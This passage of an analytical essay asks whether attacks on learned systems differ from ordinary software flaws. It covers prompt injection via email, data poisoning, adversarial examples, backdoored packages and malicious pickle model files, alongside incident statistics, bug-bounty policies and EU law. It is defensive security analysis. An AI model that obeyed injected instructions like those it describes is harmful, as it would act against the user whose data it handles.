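Sinha and colleagues go further, arguing that even if AI and ordinary software are different in kind, their vulnerabilities aren't, because attackers look for the easiest way in. This doesn't follow. Two vulnerabilities can be equally useful to an attacker and still take different expertise to fix, as a door lock and a window do.

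Their better argument for testing both together comes from a review of research on red teams, groups that attack a system to help its owners defend it. None of the 69 papers on ordinary red teams described an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teams did, but none reported exploiting the ordinary software around it. Both kinds of team could easily miss an attack like the one on Dispatch, which combined the two kinds of attack.

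### Schneier's prediction

In an earlier essay, *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020), Schneier accepted that learned systems bring new risks but predicted that most attacks would come through the software around the model. He discusses a turtle that one model classified as a gun and a stop sign that another classified as a speed limit sign. An intruder could break into the computer and switch the labels "gun" and "turtle" instead of designing a special turtle. People supply these labels, and the software can't detect that they are wrong. The model would still recognise turtles perfectly, but the system would label every one a gun. Making the model resistant to adversarial examples wouldn't prevent this.

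Schneier based the prediction on cryptography. Mathematicians have broken many ciphers, but attackers rarely try to, because it is easier to break into the computer that does the encrypting. Even ciphers that academics consider broken are often secure in practice. Schneier expected the security of learned systems to improve in the same way, until the surrounding software permanently became the weakest part.

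The essay also gives a reason for doubt. Someone who sends a model misleading inputs is using the system as its makers intended. This is safer for the attacker than breaking into a computer and may be easier to repeat on many targets.

By January 2026, Schneier was calling prompt injection "an unsolvable problem that gets worse when we give AIs tools". The later essay argues that vendors can block individual techniques, but that no general protection is possible with today's language models. It also says nobody knows whether a model could be immune if it receives commands and untrusted text through the same channel, so "unsolvable" is best read as a judgement about current models.

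The later essay doesn't withdraw the prediction, and both rest on the principle that attackers choose the weakest part of a system. But that part may now be the model. In 2020, fooling a model usually took some mathematics or a large number of queries, and the attacker got only a wrong label. A prompt injection can be a sentence of plain English in an email, and the model that reads it may be able to send files or run code. The comparison with cryptography works only while the model is harder to attack than the software around it.

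### Recorded incidents by route

The available counts mostly match Schneier's prediction. IBM (2026) asked organisations that had suffered data breaches about attacks on their AI models and applications. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). IBM found that 92% of the organisations that reported such an attack lacked proper access controls on their AI systems.

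These percentages rest on few cases. The study covered 602 breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that 21% involved AI models and applications, up from 13% a year earlier. That would be about 126 breaches, with roughly 34 for each of the two main causes. The most expensive attacks did target the models. Attacks that reconstruct private training data cost an average of $6.07 million, and prompt injections cost $5.89 million. Some injections may also have come through a compromised plug-in, so the categories don't cleanly separate the two kinds of attack.

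Many organisations run models on their own servers and leave those servers open to the internet. Camera makers made the same mistake a decade earlier. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI services, only 2% of which prompted for a login in the standard way. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) reports that the security company Pillar recorded about 972 attack sessions a day on its decoy servers over 40 days.

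Attackers often want such servers for their computing power or the passwords stored on them. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes intruders who exploited LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to language models, then collected passwords and mined cryptocurrency. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that attackers built to take over exposed models and use them for the same purposes.

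In March 2026 attackers stole the credentials for publishing the LiteLLM package and released two versions with a backdoor. People downloaded them nearly 47,000 times in three hours, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).

Model files can also be dangerous. A file of weights needs to contain only numbers, but the widely used pickle format can also hold commands, which run when somebody loads the file. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Like a macro virus, this attack hides commands in a file that people think of as data. Newer formats such as safetensors prevent it completely, because they store only the numbers and a description of them.

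OWASP (2026), a non-profit group that ranks security risks, put prompt injection first in its August list for applications that use language models. For the first time, the ranking also took recorded incidents into account. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and could classify 6,639 of them, but gave them a quarter of the weight and left the rest to a vote of practitioners, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten on the incidents alone.

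Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that companies fight injections so hard that few successful ones reach a public database. That may be true, but nobody could distinguish it from practitioners overrating the risk. A simpler explanation is that the incidents came from public vulnerability databases, which mainly record flaws in particular products. An email that misleads an assistant may leave no flawed product to report. The same problem affects Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, which counted 2,130 AI-related entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities for 2025, or 4.42% of the total.

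Help Net Security takes the opposite view in its headline, but its main evidence is that OWASP connects prompt injection with six of the ten risks on a separate list for agents. This doesn't show how many attacks fall into each category. Check Point Research counted injections and reported that detections of longer malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. These detections include failed attempts.

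Schneier's prediction has held so far for recorded attacks, though attacks that use ordinary flaws are more likely to be recorded. The route also depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants free computing power has no reason to fool a model, but fooling one may be the only way to get past a spam filter or a face scanner.

### Three tests

The comparison is more precise if we test whether there is a line of code to correct, whether the attacker uses only inputs that the system accepts from anyone in that position, without breaking in, and whether a complete fix exists. This table applies these three tests to five attacks on learned systems and two on systems that don't learn.

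| Attack | Line of code to correct? | Only permitted inputs? | Complete fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a road sign | No | Yes | No |
| Swapped labels | Usually, in whatever let the intruder in | No | Yes |
| Poisoned document | No | Yes | No |
| Injected email | No | Yes | Only by limiting what the assistant can do |
| Forged click | Yes | Yes, from another extension | Yes |
| *Factory password on a camera* | No, a setting | Yes | Yes |
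| *Flood of ordinary web requests* | No | Yes | No |

Swapping the labels is an ordinary break-in, even though the target is a learned system. The owner can fix the vulnerability, restore the list and use a cryptographic hash to detect further changes. The forged click is also ordinary, and a one-line change fixes it. A developer can remove a poisoned document by retraining, but only after identifying it. The email is a borderline case, because a design like CaMeL can block forbidden actions but can't prevent a distorted summary.

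The question about permitted inputs is the least useful because it separates only the swapped labels from the rest. The other two questions divide the first five attacks the same way, with the sign, the document and the email in one group and the labels and the click in the other. This supports Comiter, since each attack in the first group exploits what the model learned.

But a flood of web requests poses the same problem as the stickered sign. A server has to accept requests from strangers, and if an attacker's requests look like a customer's, no rule can reliably separate them. A manager who answers the telephone is in the same position. In each case, a person or system has to judge input from strangers by its content, with no exact rule for telling good from bad. People build learned systems for such tasks, because a programmer who had an exact rule wouldn't need training data. Attacks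 of this kind are therefore common against learned systems, but not unique to them.

Some features of these attacks seem to be new. A model can mistake a cat for a dog because of changes to an image that are too small for a person to see. Sinha and colleagues add that it is often hard to work out why a model failed, whereas programmers write source code for people to read. Investigators can usually find the flaw that allowed an ordinary intrusion, but when a model misbehaves, they may not be able to tell whether anyone attacked it.

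### Where vendors and the law draw the line

Software companies publish rules about which flaws outsiders may report and which they will pay for. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected these rules from 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI in their rules. Among those that did, some weaknesses were much more welcome than others:

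| Weakness | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

Companies' handling of these reports doesn't follow Comiter's division, though the numbers are small. Most companies that mention adversarial examples, data poisoning or prompt injection accept reports about them, although none of these attacks has a complete fix. Eight companies say they exclude something because it has no demonstrated impact, seven because the model is behaving as expected, and only two because they couldn't patch it. Google gives both kinds of reason for excluding jailbreaks, saying that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent fully.

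Companies therefore mostly judge reports by who gets hurt. One policy accepts a report only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data. An email with injected instructions that make the model delete the user's calendar would qualify, while a hidden line in a CV that earns its author a better score might not. Companies don't sharply separate AI flaws from other flaws in what they pay, either. Of 33 companies that publish rewards for AI flaws, 20 pay the same as for other flaws, nine generally pay more and four pay less.

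Article 15 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act comes closer to Comiter's view. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. This requirement covers swapped labels and forged clicks. The article then separately lists "AI specific vulnerabilities", including data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. This list includes the stickered sign and the poisoned document by name or nearly so. It doesn't mention prompt injection, though a regulator could treat that as an input designed to make the model err.

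For these weaknesses, the Act requires measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, where appropriate. It doesn't require a complete fix, because that requirement would effectively ban current models from high-risk uses.

The Cyber Resilience Act's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is stricter as written. Adversarial examples are a well-known way to fool person detectors, so a literal reading might keep every camera with such a detector off the market. The more likely reading relies on the Act's definition of "exploitable", which covers only weaknesses that attackers could use in practice, and on the risk assessment that every maker must carry out. A camera maker could then sell the detector after considering who might try to fool it and what would happen if they succeeded. An alarm that relied only on the detector would be harder to justify than one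 that also had a door sensor.
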